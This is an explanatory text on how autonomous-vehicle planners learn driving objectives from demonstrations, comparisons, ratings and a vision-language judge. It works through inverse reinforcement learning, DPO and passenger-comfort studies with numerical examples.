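Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with inconsistent drivers by making the choice a matter of probability. In their model, a trajectory's probability falls exponentially as its weighted cost rises:

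P(trajectory) = exp(−cost) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all available trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with equal costs are equally likely, and one whose cost is 1 higher is about 37% as likely. Many distributions would reproduce a driver's average features. This one has the highest entropy, meaning its probabilities are the most spread out, so it adds no preference that the averages do not require.

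Suppose engineers have recorded 100 stops by one driver, each close to one of three options:

- harsh: 1 second lost, braking of 3 m/s² (12 stops)
- medium: 2 seconds lost, braking of 2 m/s² (55 stops)
- gentle: 4 seconds lost, braking of 1 m/s² (33 stops)

The driver loses 2.54 seconds on average, and the average squared braking is 3.61. Fitting the weights takes five steps:

1. Guess the weights, for example a = 1 and b = 1.
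2. Compute each option's cost and, from the costs, its probability.
3. Compute the average features that those probabilities imply.
4. Compare them with the driver's. If the model loses more time than the driver, raise a. If it brakes less, lower b.
5. Go back to step 2 until the averages match.

With the first guess, the model's average time loss is 3.45 seconds and its average squared braking is 1.84. Moving each weight by a tenth of the difference gives a = 1.09 and b = 0.82.

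| Stage | a | b | Harsh / medium / gentle | Seconds lost | Squared braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5% / 27% / 73% | 3.45 | 1.84 |
| After one round | 1.09 | 0.82 | 2% / 42% / 56% | 3.10 | 2.42 |
| Final fit | 1.02 | 0.51 | 12% / 55% / 33% | 2.54 | 3.61 |

The 12 harsh stops no longer cause a contradiction. The fitted ratio is 0.5, which lies within the limits from the earlier choices.

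In this model, the scale of the weights describes how consistent the driver is. Doubling both weights leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the share of medium stops from 55% to 71%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%. A driver with large fitted weights is predictable, but does not necessarily care more about comfort or time than a driver with small ones.

A real driver has many more than three possible trajectories, and most of the computing goes into step 3. For routes through a road network, Ziebart and colleagues found an efficient way to add up the alternatives without listing them. For continuous steering and braking, engineers usually generate a sample of candidate trajectories. *HAD-Gen* (2025) does this by fitting smooth polynomial curves from the vehicle's recorded starting point. The choice of sample affects the inferred objective, because the same driver looks more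 careful when the other candidates are more reckless.

### Results from real drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on route choice. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh and described each route with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted the feature weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

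On average, the route predicted from the learned weights covered 78.8% of the distance that the taxi actually drove, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The learned weights therefore predicted routes better than travel time alone, but travel time alone explained most of what the drivers did. The study does not show that passengers would have chosen the predicted routes.

In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) studied how a car is handled rather than which route it takes. They wanted to spare users from adjusting many separate settings for acceleration, following distance and lane changes. A person drives the car manually in the style they want, and the software fits the weights of a cost function to the recording. The fitting loop is much like the one above, but instead of averaging over all possible trajectories,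 it uses the features of the single most likely one, which is far quicker to compute. In autonomous mode, the controller then plans with the fitted cost function. Using data from real drivers, the researchers found that the method could learn and reproduce different styles. This result is about how well the car imitates the driver, and there is evidence that people may not want a car that drives as they do.

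*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) measures how well such a fit explains individual decisions when two small vehicles travel next to each other. At each sampled moment, the planner generated its usual set of candidate movements, and the researchers treated the one closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds as the driver's choice. They calculated distances between the two vehicles from the partner's recorded movements, not predicted ones, so that prediction errors would not distort the weights.

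| Weights | Log-likelihood | Equivalent probability of the driver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | −4.774 | 1 in 118 |
| All equal | −3.786 | 1 in 44 |
| Fitted to the drivers | −3.346 | 1 in 28 |

Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to what the driver did, so values nearer zero are better. Fitting the weights helped, but equal weights already gave about 70% of the improvement over chance, so most of the explanatory power came from the engineers' choice of features.

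The researchers then adjusted several of the fitted weights by hand before using them, because a fit that ranks candidates at a single moment misses effects that build up over a whole run. Their examples are pairs swapping sides and vehicles spinning in place.

### What recordings of driving leave open

More data reduces random error, but some ambiguity about what drivers want remains however much driving is recorded. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch noted in 2021 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They also showed that, for models with built-in randomness like the maximum-entropy one, observing people pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a driver always slows down on a narrow street with a school. Either the width or the school could be the cause. Recordings from a wide street with a school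 and a narrow street without one would separate the two, provided the driver's priorities are the same on all three streets.

If drivers slow near schools but the engineers never included schools as a feature, the fitting loop can only account for the slowing through other features. It would raise the penalty for speed on narrow streets, and the car would then drive too slowly down a narrow lane with no school and too fast past a school on a wide road. Abbeel and Ng proved that when the listed features cannot express the true reward exactly, the loss of performance is limited by the largest error in the reward at any state. This limit is useful when the error is small everywhere, but it is too loose to help if the error is large in even one state, such as when a child steps into the road.

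Rare events cause a related problem. The careful driver in the simulator never hit anything. If no recorded drive contains a collision but some candidate trajectories do, a larger collision penalty always fits the data slightly better, so the fitting loop would keep increasing it. In practice, a regularisation term, which discourages large weights, determines the final value. Recordings of safe drivers would barely distinguish the crash penalties of 10,000 and 8 million points in the earlier example, although the two imply very different acceptable crash rates.

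People also have driving habits that an autonomous vehicle should not learn. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (Huang, Zhang and Peng, 2018) analysed 3.7 million kilometres of driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. In free-flowing traffic, average speeds were very close to the posted limit on local roads but well above it on highways. Drivers following another car on a highway stayed an average of 1.42 seconds behind it. At 20 m/s that is 28 metres, compared with the safe distance of 43 metres in the earlier example from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The shortest gap that drivers regularly left was about 0.44 seconds, or 9 metres at that speed.

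Huang and colleagues treat such measurements as a guide to local etiquette, because a car that behaves very differently from the traffic around it may contribute to crashes. Whether a learned objective should include human speeding depends on its use. *HAD-Gen* fits rewards to human driving to fill a simulator with realistic traffic, so its model should include speeding. Designers of a controller for a real car have to decide separately which habits to keep, because the recordings don't show which ones a car should copy. The 2025 survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* still lists imperfect demonstrators as a central concern for inverse reinforcement learning.

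The maximum-entropy model handles random mistakes well because they partly cancel out, but it treats consistent mistakes as preferences. If nearly every driver follows too closely because people underestimate stopping distances, the fitted weights will represent a preference for short gaps.

The inferred objective can also be wrong when the driver saw something the sensors did not record, or the reverse. A driver may slow down after noticing a ball roll between parked cars. If the recording contains no ball, the driver appears to dislike speed. The lidar may also record a cyclist whom the driver never noticed. If the driver passes 50 cm away, the inferred objective then includes a willingness to pass cyclists closely.

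The instructions given to drivers also matter. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) estimated individual weights on sideways error and heading error for ten licensed drivers, aged 23 to 32, who followed a set line in a simulator. The recordings covered only driving at a steady speed. Such weights may describe how each person steers when asked to follow a line, which is useful for handing control back smoothly, but they are weak evidence of how closely the person wants a car to follow a line without that instruction.

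One way to get more informative recordings is to use the moments when people object to what the car is doing. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* describes a method that refines the car's safety constraints by learning from users taking over the controls. A takeover shows that the person disliked what the car was about to do, but not how strongly, or whether the car's plan was unsafe.

### Copying behaviour without its objective

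Engineers can also skip inferring an objective. In behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, they train a network to reduce the difference between its output and what a human driver did in the same recorded situation. This is much easier to apply to millions of recorded drives because it does not require anyone to choose features or solve a planning problem at every round. According to Yang and colleagues, most end-to-end systems begin their training this way.

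A planned trajectory's average distance from the human driver's recorded one is a poor measure of driving quality. Suppose the recording gives the car's position every half second. One planned trajectory is half a metre ahead of the human at every point. Another alternates between half a metre ahead and half a metre behind. Both have the same average error, but to follow the second, the car would have to alternate between accelerating and braking at about 8 m/s², which is close to emergency braking.

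Copied behaviour also degrades once the car leaves the situations in the recordings. A heading error of half a degree at 40 km/h moves the car about 10 cm sideways each second. After five seconds it is about half a metre off its line. The human drivers were seldom there, so the network has few examples of how to recover. Its next command is likely to be worse, and the errors accumulate. A common remedy is to let the network drive in simulation, have a teacher supply the right action for each situation it gets into, and add those examples to its training data.

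A controller that plans with an objective inferred from human driving is more likely to cope with an unfamiliar position than one that copies demonstrations directly. If the objective penalises distance from the lane centre, the controller can compute a way back from half a metre off even if no human demonstrated one. Abbeel and Ng measured part of this advantage on a simulated grid, where their method needed far fewer demonstrations than direct copying to approach the expert's performance. However, they built the grid so that the true reward was a weighted sum of the features they gave the method.

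An objective also carries over to a different vehicle. Software that copies a car driver might begin braking 40 metres before a junction, and it would begin at the same point in a loaded van with weaker brakes. A planner that combined the driver's weights on time and braking with a model of the van would begin earlier.

Engineers can also read and edit a short list of weights. Anyone who looked at the objective learned from the driver who hit other cars would notice the reward for collisions. This advantage shrinks with newer methods that replace the weighted sum with a neural network trained to score human trajectories better than others. Such a network can represent features that nobody thought to list, but its priorities are about as hard to read as those of a network that copies behaviour directly.

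### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied the same reasoning to the designer. They treat a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its author wanted, and assume that the author chose it because it worked well in the situations used for testing. In their model, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward rises exponentially with how good the resulting behaviour is by the designer's true standard:

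P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true score of the resulting behaviour in the tests)

The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing a reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the one the designer wrote.

Suppose an engineer uses tests on dry roads to tune a cost function's weights for lost time and braking, and leaves a third weight, for speed on ice, at zero. A third weight of 0, 5 or 500 would have produced the same driving in those tests, so the zero is not evidence of how the engineer wants the car to behave on ice. An ordinary controller would still apply the zero as written and drive across a frozen bridge at full speed. With inverse reward design, the controller keeps all the plausible weights and chooses a trajectory that does acceptably even under the worst of them, so it slows down. In small simulated worlds, a robot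 using this method generally avoided terrain that its designer had not anticipated.

The assumption fits the trial-and-error tuning that Knox and colleagues found. Inverse reward design treats the result of such tuning as evidence of what the engineer wants on the training roads, and leaves open what the engineer wants in situations the training didn't cover. A car that assumes the worst about everything new may be too cautious and stop for a harmless patch of coloured tarmac. The method also treats anything the engineer overlooked during the tests as intended.

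This method also requires a lot of computation. To turn the formula into a probability, the software must compare the written reward with every other reward the designer could have written, and solve a planning problem for each to find out how the car would behave. Five weights with ten possible values each give 100,000 alternatives, which would take just under three hours at a tenth of a second per planning problem. Ten weights would take more than 30 years. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximated the comparison with a sample of alternative rewards. Engineers can do much of this work before the car drives, but the planner must still evaluate each trajectory under many possible objectives instead of one.

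## Learning objectives from comparisons and ratings

Recordings show only what drivers did, but people can judge driving they have never done. A passenger without a licence can tell that one stop was gentler than another. Engineers collect such judgements as comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories, or as ratings, in which a person gives a single trajectory a number.

Ratings work well only if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Suppose a strict rater would give a good stop 6 out of 10 and a bad one 4, while a lenient rater would give them 9 and 7. If the strict rater sees only the good stop and the lenient rater only the bad one, the bad stop gets the higher rating. If each rater compares the two stops instead, both choose the good one. Comparisons also don't require raters to remember what they meant by a 7 an hour earlier.

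A comparison does not show how much better one trajectory is, or whether either is acceptable. A person can prefer a near miss to a crash without wanting either. People also disagree about comparisons, as the annotators did in the study by Helou and colleagues.

### From choices to rewards

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that researchers still use to turn comparisons into rewards. The chance that someone prefers trajectory A to trajectory B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

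P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the maximum-entropy model with only two options and with rewards instead of costs. In the earlier braking example, weights of 1 on lost seconds and 0.5 on squared braking give rewards of −5.5 for the harsh stop, −4 for the medium stop and −4.5 for the gentle stop.

| Comparison | Difference in reward | Chance of preferring the one named first |
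|---|---|---|
| Medium or harsh | 1.5 | 82% |
| Gentle or harsh | 1.0 | 73% |
| Medium or gentle | 0.5 | 62% |

Engineers learn rewards by working backwards from people's choices. If 73 of 100 people choose the gentle stop over the harsh one, the difference in reward is log(73/27), or about 1.0. Engineers can also check the model's predictions. The first two rows of the table imply the third, so if most people chose the gentle stop over the medium one, no set of three rewards would fit all the answers.

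### Choosing which questions to ask

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia, 2017) describes software that chooses which questions to ask people, because people tire of answering them. The method models a person's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars. For each question, the software generates two simulated drives and the person picks the one they prefer. The software chooses the pair so that the answer will rule out as many of the remaining possible weights as it can.

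Suppose the ratio of a driver's weight on squared braking to their weight on lost seconds could be anything from 0 to 2. The software could ask whether the driver would rather lose 4 seconds with braking of 1 m/s², or 1 second with braking of 2 m/s². A driver with a ratio of 1 would find the two options equally good, so either answer rules out half the range. Ten such questions, each aimed at the middle of the remaining range, would narrow it to a width of about 0.002. If the first question's options were instead equally good at a ratio of 1.9, the answer would usually rule out only a twentieth of the range.

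People's answers are not fully reliable, especially when two options score almost equally, where the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose almost at random. The software therefore treats weights that conflict with an answer as less probable instead of ruling them out. Engineers must also list the features in advance, which is difficult when the planner is one large neural network.

### Direct preference optimisation

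Researchers now mostly use comparisons to refine a planner that has already learned to drive by imitation. They could fit a reward function to the comparisons and then train the planner on it by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, combines the two steps. For each pair, it changes the planner to reduce this loss:

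loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

- w is the preferred trajectory and l is the rejected one, both for the same scene.
- π(w) is the probability that the planner now gives to w.
- π₀(w) is the probability that a frozen copy, saved after imitation learning, gives to w.
- log(π(w) / π₀(w)) is positive if training has made w more likely, and negative if it has made w less likely.
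- The square bracket measures how far training has shifted the planner towards w and away from l.
- β is a number that engineers choose to set how much a given shift counts.
- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the result into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
- −log makes the loss small when that probability is close to 1.

The loss treats β × log(π / π₀) as the trajectory's reward. To see why, suppose a planner maximises its average reward minus β times a measure of how far it has moved from the frozen copy. The best such planner gives a trajectory y the probability π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

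R(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β × log Z

The normalizing term Z is the same for every trajectory in a scene, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one trajectory's reward from another's. The planner therefore learns a reward function without anyone writing one down, but engineers have no list of weights to inspect.

Suppose that after imitation learning the planner gives the preferred trajectory a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.30. At first both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Training then changes the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.15, which raises the bracket to 1.39. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, a common choice in driving research, it falls only to 0.63, so training keeps widening the gap between the probabilities. A small β lets the planner move far from what it learned by imitation.

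The loss can also fall while the preferred trajectory becomes less likely. If the two probabilities drop to 0.05 and 0.03, the bracket is 1.61, which lowers the loss further. But the planner is now half as likely to choose the preferred trajectory as it was at the start, and the lost probability has gone to trajectories that nobody judged.

### Where the pairs come from

The formula works the same way whoever or whatever picked the winner, so the source of the pairs determines whose preferences the planner learns. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used takeovers, in which an expert takes control from the planner. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used rule scores. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images.

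| Source of pairs | Preferred | Rejected | Whose standard the planner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers (*TakeAD*) | What the expert did after taking over | What the planner was most likely to do | The expert's, in this case a rule-based program |
| Rule scores (*DriveDPO*) | The candidate that best combines similarity to the human driver with a high NAVSIM score | A candidate close to the human's trajectory but with a low NAVSIM score | The recorded driver's and the score designers' |
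| Vision-language model (*VL-DPO*) | The candidate that the model picks out of 12 | Each of the other 11 | The model's |

Takeovers by human drivers are attractive data because the driver had something at stake. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used real takeovers from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They sorted them into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", to find scenes where driving style matters, such as overtaking through the oncoming lane. Their method, TrajHF, uses reinforcement learning to reward the planner for staying close to trajectories that people drove in the chosen style, rather than turning the takeovers into comparison pairs.

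Takeover data are not public, so Liu and colleagues simulated takeovers in CARLA. Their expert was PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that receives the exact position and speed of everything in the simulator. The expert takes over from the learned planner for two seconds when it foresees a collision or when their steering differs too much. In each round, the learned planner first imitates the expert's corrections and then trains on preference pairs, using a variant of DPO that needs no frozen reference copy of the planner.

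After four rounds, the planner successfully completed 41% of Bench2Drive routes, up from 25%. In a separate comparison, it succeeded on 30% of routes when trained only to imitate the corrections, 33% when trained only on the pairs and 35% when trained on both. Adding the pairs therefore improved on imitation alone, but they reflect the preferences of whoever programmed PDM-Lite. PDM-Lite completed 83% of the routes.

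Shang and colleagues wanted to stop a planner from choosing trajectories that look human but are unsafe, such as one that runs half a metre from the human's path but clips a parked car. For each scene, they sampled 1,024 candidates from the planner. They rejected the candidate closest to the human's trajectory among those with a NAVSIM score below 0.3. To limit drift, they penalised divergence from a frozen copy of the planner and kept part of the original training loss.

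The planner's NAVSIM score rose from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100. Training on pairs of the best and worst candidates raised it only to 89.3, which suggests that a rejected trajectory is more useful for training when it is hard to tell from a good one. The same formula scored both the training pairs and the final driving, so the gain does not show that people would prefer the result. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot capture every risk.

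### Waymo's rated scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset published by Waymo that includes human judgements. The dataset has 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long and recorded by eight cameras. The researchers chose rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter rider falling. In a sample of about 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept 0.1% of the driving, and people then rejected 70% of that.

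For each scene, a prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds. Software reduces them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. A trained rater picks three, including at least one good one, and scores each out of 10. The rater deducts 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving.

This scheme partly addresses Song and colleagues' objection that nobody could tell a 7 from an 8. But under the basic deductions, a trajectory with only a safety fault scores 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. Raters may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

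The raters also see what the other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but a driver has to decide without that information. If a trajectory passes close to a child who happens to stand still, a rater who knows the outcome may judge it too favorably.

The rater feedback score then measures how close a planner's own trajectory comes to the rated ones:

1. Measure the sideways and lengthwise distances between the planned trajectory and each rated one, at 3 seconds and at 5 seconds.
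2. Divide each distance by its limit. At 40 km/h or more, the limits are 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise at 3 seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m at 5 seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, to half these values at a crawl.
3. Call the larger of the two results d. If d is 1 or less, the planner gets the full rating. Otherwise it gets the rating × 0.1^(d − 1).
4. Keep the best result over the three rated trajectories at each time, and average the two times.
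5. Raise any final score below 4 to 4.

Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a fallen branch, and a rater has given 10 to a trajectory that passes wide of it and 6 to one that passes close. At 3 seconds, the planned trajectory is level with the wide one and 0.8 m to its side, so it scores 10. At 5 seconds, it is 2.7 m to the side of the wide one, so d is 1.5 and the score would be 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. But it is also only 1.5 m from the close trajectory, so it scores 6 instead. The final score is (10 + 6) / 2 = 8.

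When people rate several trajectories, a planner can score well without copying the recorded driver. In a plot of 19 entries to Waymo's challenge, the score was only mildly related to average displacement error, the mean distance from the recorded trajectory.

But the limits are generous enough that, at 5 seconds, a car can be 1.5 m closer to a cyclist than the top-rated trajectory and still get full marks. The minimum score of 4 also hides differences between bad trajectories. A trajectory that hits a pedestrian scores the same as one that stops for no reason if neither is near a rated trajectory.

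### A vision-language model as the judge

Paying people to compare trajectories is slow, so Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, tested whether a vision-language model could do it instead. MotionLM, a model that predicts movements in traffic, proposed 12 trajectories for the car. The researchers showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro five recent camera views, a top-down picture of each proposal, and the car's speed and route. They prompted Gemini to consider the scene, the important objects, their likely movements and the risks before picking a trajectory. They then paired the chosen trajectory with each of the other 11 for use in direct preference optimization (DPO).

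Before using the pairs, the researchers fine-tuned MotionLM to imitate the top-rated trajectory in each scene. They also tried giving the planner Gemini's recommended manoeuvre, such as "left lane change", as an input. The table shows the rater feedback score for MotionLM's central proposal and the average score over all 12 proposals, along with the average displacement error from the top-rated trajectory.

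| Training | Score, central proposal | Score, average of 12 | Displacement error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.292 | 7.083 | 3.195 |
| Imitation of top-rated trajectories | 7.844 | 7.861 | 3.075 |
| Imitation, with Gemini's manoeuvre as input | 8.060 | 8.032 | 2.715 |
| Imitation, then DPO on Gemini's pairs | 8.163 | 8.069 | 2.875 |

Imitating the top-rated trajectories raised the average score from 7.08 to 7.86 and cut the displacement error from 3.19 to 3.07 metres. DPO then raised the score to 8.07 and cut the error to 2.88. People's ratings therefore account for almost four fifths of the total gain in average score, while Gemini's pairs account for most of the reduction in error. Using Gemini's manoeuvre as an input gave the lowest error, but Gemini would have to run while the car is driving, whereas DPO uses it only during training.

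*VL-DPO* concludes that Gemini's choices are a good substitute for human preferences, but the evidence is mixed. Gemini's picks from the original MotionLM's proposals scored 7.297, compared with 7.228 for MotionLM's most likely trajectories. Always taking MotionLM's central proposal scored almost as high, at 7.292. Gemini's picks did have a lower displacement error than the most likely trajectories, at 2.95 metres instead of 3.19.

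The researchers also ran DPO with pairs from the human ratings. After imitation, Gemini's pairs gave a better central score (8.164 against 8.014), while the human pairs gave a lower error (2.67 metres against 2.88). The comparison favours Gemini, because each scene had 11 pairs from Gemini and at most three from people. *VL-DPO* suggests that the larger number of comparisons helped, but a fair test of the judges would use the same number from each. The paper reports no margins of error for these differences.

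Without the imitation step, DPO on Gemini's pairs raised the central score only from 7.29 to 7.44, and the displacement error grew from 3.11 to 3.79 metres. The starting error differs slightly between the paper's two sets of results. This fits the weakness in the DPO formula, which rewards a planner for moving away from rejected trajectories even if it gets no closer to a good one.

A substitute judge is less worrying here because people's ratings decide the final result. If Gemini had consistently preferred bad driving, the scores should have fallen. But an average over a few hundred scenes could miss a rare and serious mistake. GPT-5 did worse, barely beating chance in the test by Song and colleagues.

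### Labels without pairs

A pairwise comparison uses only two of the trajectories from a scene. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each trajectory separately as desirable or undesirable. It adapts Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a method from language-model research named after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

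Their planner scores 256 candidates for each scene. An automatic evaluator takes the quarter closest to the human driver's trajectory and sorts them by a reward based on the parts of the NAVSIM score and similarity to the human. Candidates above one threshold are desirable, those below another are undesirable, and those in between set the reference point. With r = log(π / π₀), as in DPO, and z as the average r of the middle group, the losses are:

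desirable: 1 − σ(β × (r − z))

undesirable: 1 − σ(β × (z − r))

Training makes desirable trajectories more likely relative to mediocre ones and undesirable trajectories less likely. A scene in which every candidate is bad can still be used for training, whereas a pairwise comparison would require labeling one of the bad candidates as preferred.

Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6. The fine-tuning combined the labels with direct training on the reward, and they did not test the reward training without the labels, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed. The labels come from rules and thresholds that the researchers set, but the same method could use a passenger's thumbs up or down after a ride.

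### When raters disagree

Suppose that 50 of 100 passengers always choose a gentle stop over a quick one, and the other 50 always choose the quick one. The Bradley–Terry model gives both stops the same reward, as it would if all 100 passengers had no preference. A planner trained on the pooled answers cannot learn that there are two groups. If it alternated between gentle and quick stops, each group would dislike half of them.

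Researchers usually average such differences away. To test TrajHF, Li and colleagues asked five professional annotators to compare the planner's trajectories before and after fine-tuning, without knowing which was which, in 199 scenes where the original planner had clearly missed the intended aggressive style. On average, they judged the fine-tuned planner at least as good as the original in 75% of scenes, compared with 65% for a version fine-tuned by ordinary imitation.

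Averaging limits the influence of one unusual annotator, but the 75% could come from five annotators who broadly agreed or who consistently disagreed. It also counts ties as successes, so it does not show how often the annotators preferred the new planner. They judged which trajectory fitted the requested style, and might not have wanted to ride in either car. Li and colleagues acknowledge that human annotations can be subjective and inconsistent.

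Engineers can keep each person's answers separate and look for groups of people who answered similarly before fitting a model. Waymo's dataset keeps some variety because it includes ratings for three trajectories per scene, so waiting behind an obstacle and going round it can both score well. But it publishes only one score per trajectory and doesn't show how much raters differed.

### From recorded scenes to traffic

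*VL-DPO*, Waymo's rater feedback score and the NAVSIM tests are all open-loop, meaning that the planner proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene that doesn't react to it. Xu, Lin and colleagues chose this approach because simulating realistic camera images for every scene would take too much computing. In real traffic, other drivers may or may not stop when a car edges forward at a junction, and the planner's next decision depends on what they do.

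In *TakeAD*, the success rate in reactive traffic rose from 25% to 41%, while the open-loop error got slightly worse, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres. Researchers who looked only at the open-loop error would have rejected a much better planner. They could also make the opposite mistake with EvaDrive, which had a near-human NAVSIM score but failed most Bench2Drive routes.

Shang and colleagues also tested their planner on Bench2Drive, but they did not report a result there without DPO, so the gain from their preference pairs is known only for recorded scenes. Bench2Drive's traffic is simulated, and none of these studies reports a test on a public road.

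## What passengers want from the ride

Passengers feel the braking, unlike people who compare trajectories on a screen. Engineers have to represent what passengers feel with quantities that a computer can calculate, usually acceleration and braking along the road, sideways acceleration in bends, and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes).

### How comfort becomes numbers

One way to choose limits for these quantities is to measure how people drive. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues did this in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), taking the limits for three automated driving styles from recordings of people driving on rural roads. Their "passive" style uses the 15th percentile of each measured value, "rail" uses the mean, and "sportive" uses the 85th percentile. The last two columns of the table follow from the limits, leaving out response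 time.

| Style | Acceleration limit (m/s²) | Braking limit (m/s²) | Cornering limit (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Top speed in a bend of 100 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 31 m | 71 km/h |
| Rail | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 25 m | 78 km/h |
| Sportive | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 20 m | 86 km/h |

These limits do not cover jerk. A car that takes one second to build up steadily to braking of 3.1 m/s² has a jerk of 3.1 m/s³. If it takes a fifth of a second, the jerk is 15.5 m/s³ and the passengers' heads snap forward, although the peak braking is the same. The comfort test in the NAVSIM benchmark allows 4.13 m/s³ along the direction of travel, so the gradual stop passes and the abrupt one fails. Engineers who penalize jerk instead of limiting it often add up squared jerk over time. For a steady build-up to braking a over time T, that sum is a²/T, so the penalty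 for the abrupt stop is five times as large.

A comfort limit cannot be an absolute constraint. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. With braking capped at 3.1 m/s², the car is still doing about 22 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian, even if it responds instantly. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops with more than five metres to spare. Designers therefore have to let the car exceed its comfort limits in an emergency, and decide how likely an emergency must be before it does so.

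A ride can also stay within every comfort limit at each moment and still be unpleasant. Motion sickness comes mainly from slow, repeated swaying, at around one cycle every five seconds. If the sideways acceleration swings between 1 m/s² left and right at that rate, the jerk never exceeds 1.3 m/s³, but half an hour of this motion could make a passenger ill.

Passengers can be frightened without feeling any acceleration, for example when the car holds the exact centre of its lane as a lorry comes the other way. According to Haselberger and colleagues, human drivers tend to move away from oncoming traffic, especially lorries, and seldom follow the lane centre strictly. Passengers cannot steer, so they depend on the car to move away.

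Passengers also dislike being surprised. If they can see a queue ahead, they brace themselves before the car slows, but the same braking on an empty road alarms them. Researchers measure these reactions by asking people how predictable, natural and stressful the drive felt.

### Being driven the way one drives

Research on learning a driver's style from demonstrations rests on the assumption that people want a car to drive as they do. Basu and colleagues tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), with 15 people in the United States and a simple simulator. The participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They chose the style they thought was theirs, but they drove more aggressively than that.

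Haselberger and colleagues ran a larger test in a simulator that moves a complete car cabin to reproduce the forces of driving. They recruited 42 people in Germany, but ten had to stop because of motion sickness. The remaining 32 had an average age of 29. The test road was a digital copy of a real five-kilometre rural road with more than 30 bends, and four lorries came the other way at fixed points.

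Each participant first steered along the road while the simulator controlled the speed and the researchers secretly recorded the steering. Participants then rode along the same road in the passive, rail and sportive styles and in a replay of their own steering, each in clear weather and in rain. They did not know which style was which.

| Average rating | Passive | Rail | Own driving replayed | Sportive |
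|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation (out of 10) | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Ride comfort (out of 10) | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Satisfaction (out of 10) | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Trust in the system (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Belief that the developers take passengers' well-being seriously (out of 5) | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Participants rated their own driving below the passive style on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. The last measure was the developers' intentions. The same developers made all four styles, so participants apparently judged those intentions by how the car took a bend.

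A low score for the replay, however, could partly reflect clumsy steering that participants would not show in their own cars. They drove in a simulator that half of them had never used, and Haselberger and colleagues note that simulator driving can be less steady than real driving. The comparison between the passive and sportive styles is more reliable because both came from recordings of real driving, but the styles differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference people disliked.

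Some participants liked the replay of their own driving far more than others did, which the average doesn't show. Comfort ratings for the replay had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the passive style. The ratings also leave out the ten people who became ill, a quarter of the sample, and gentle driving may matter most to them.

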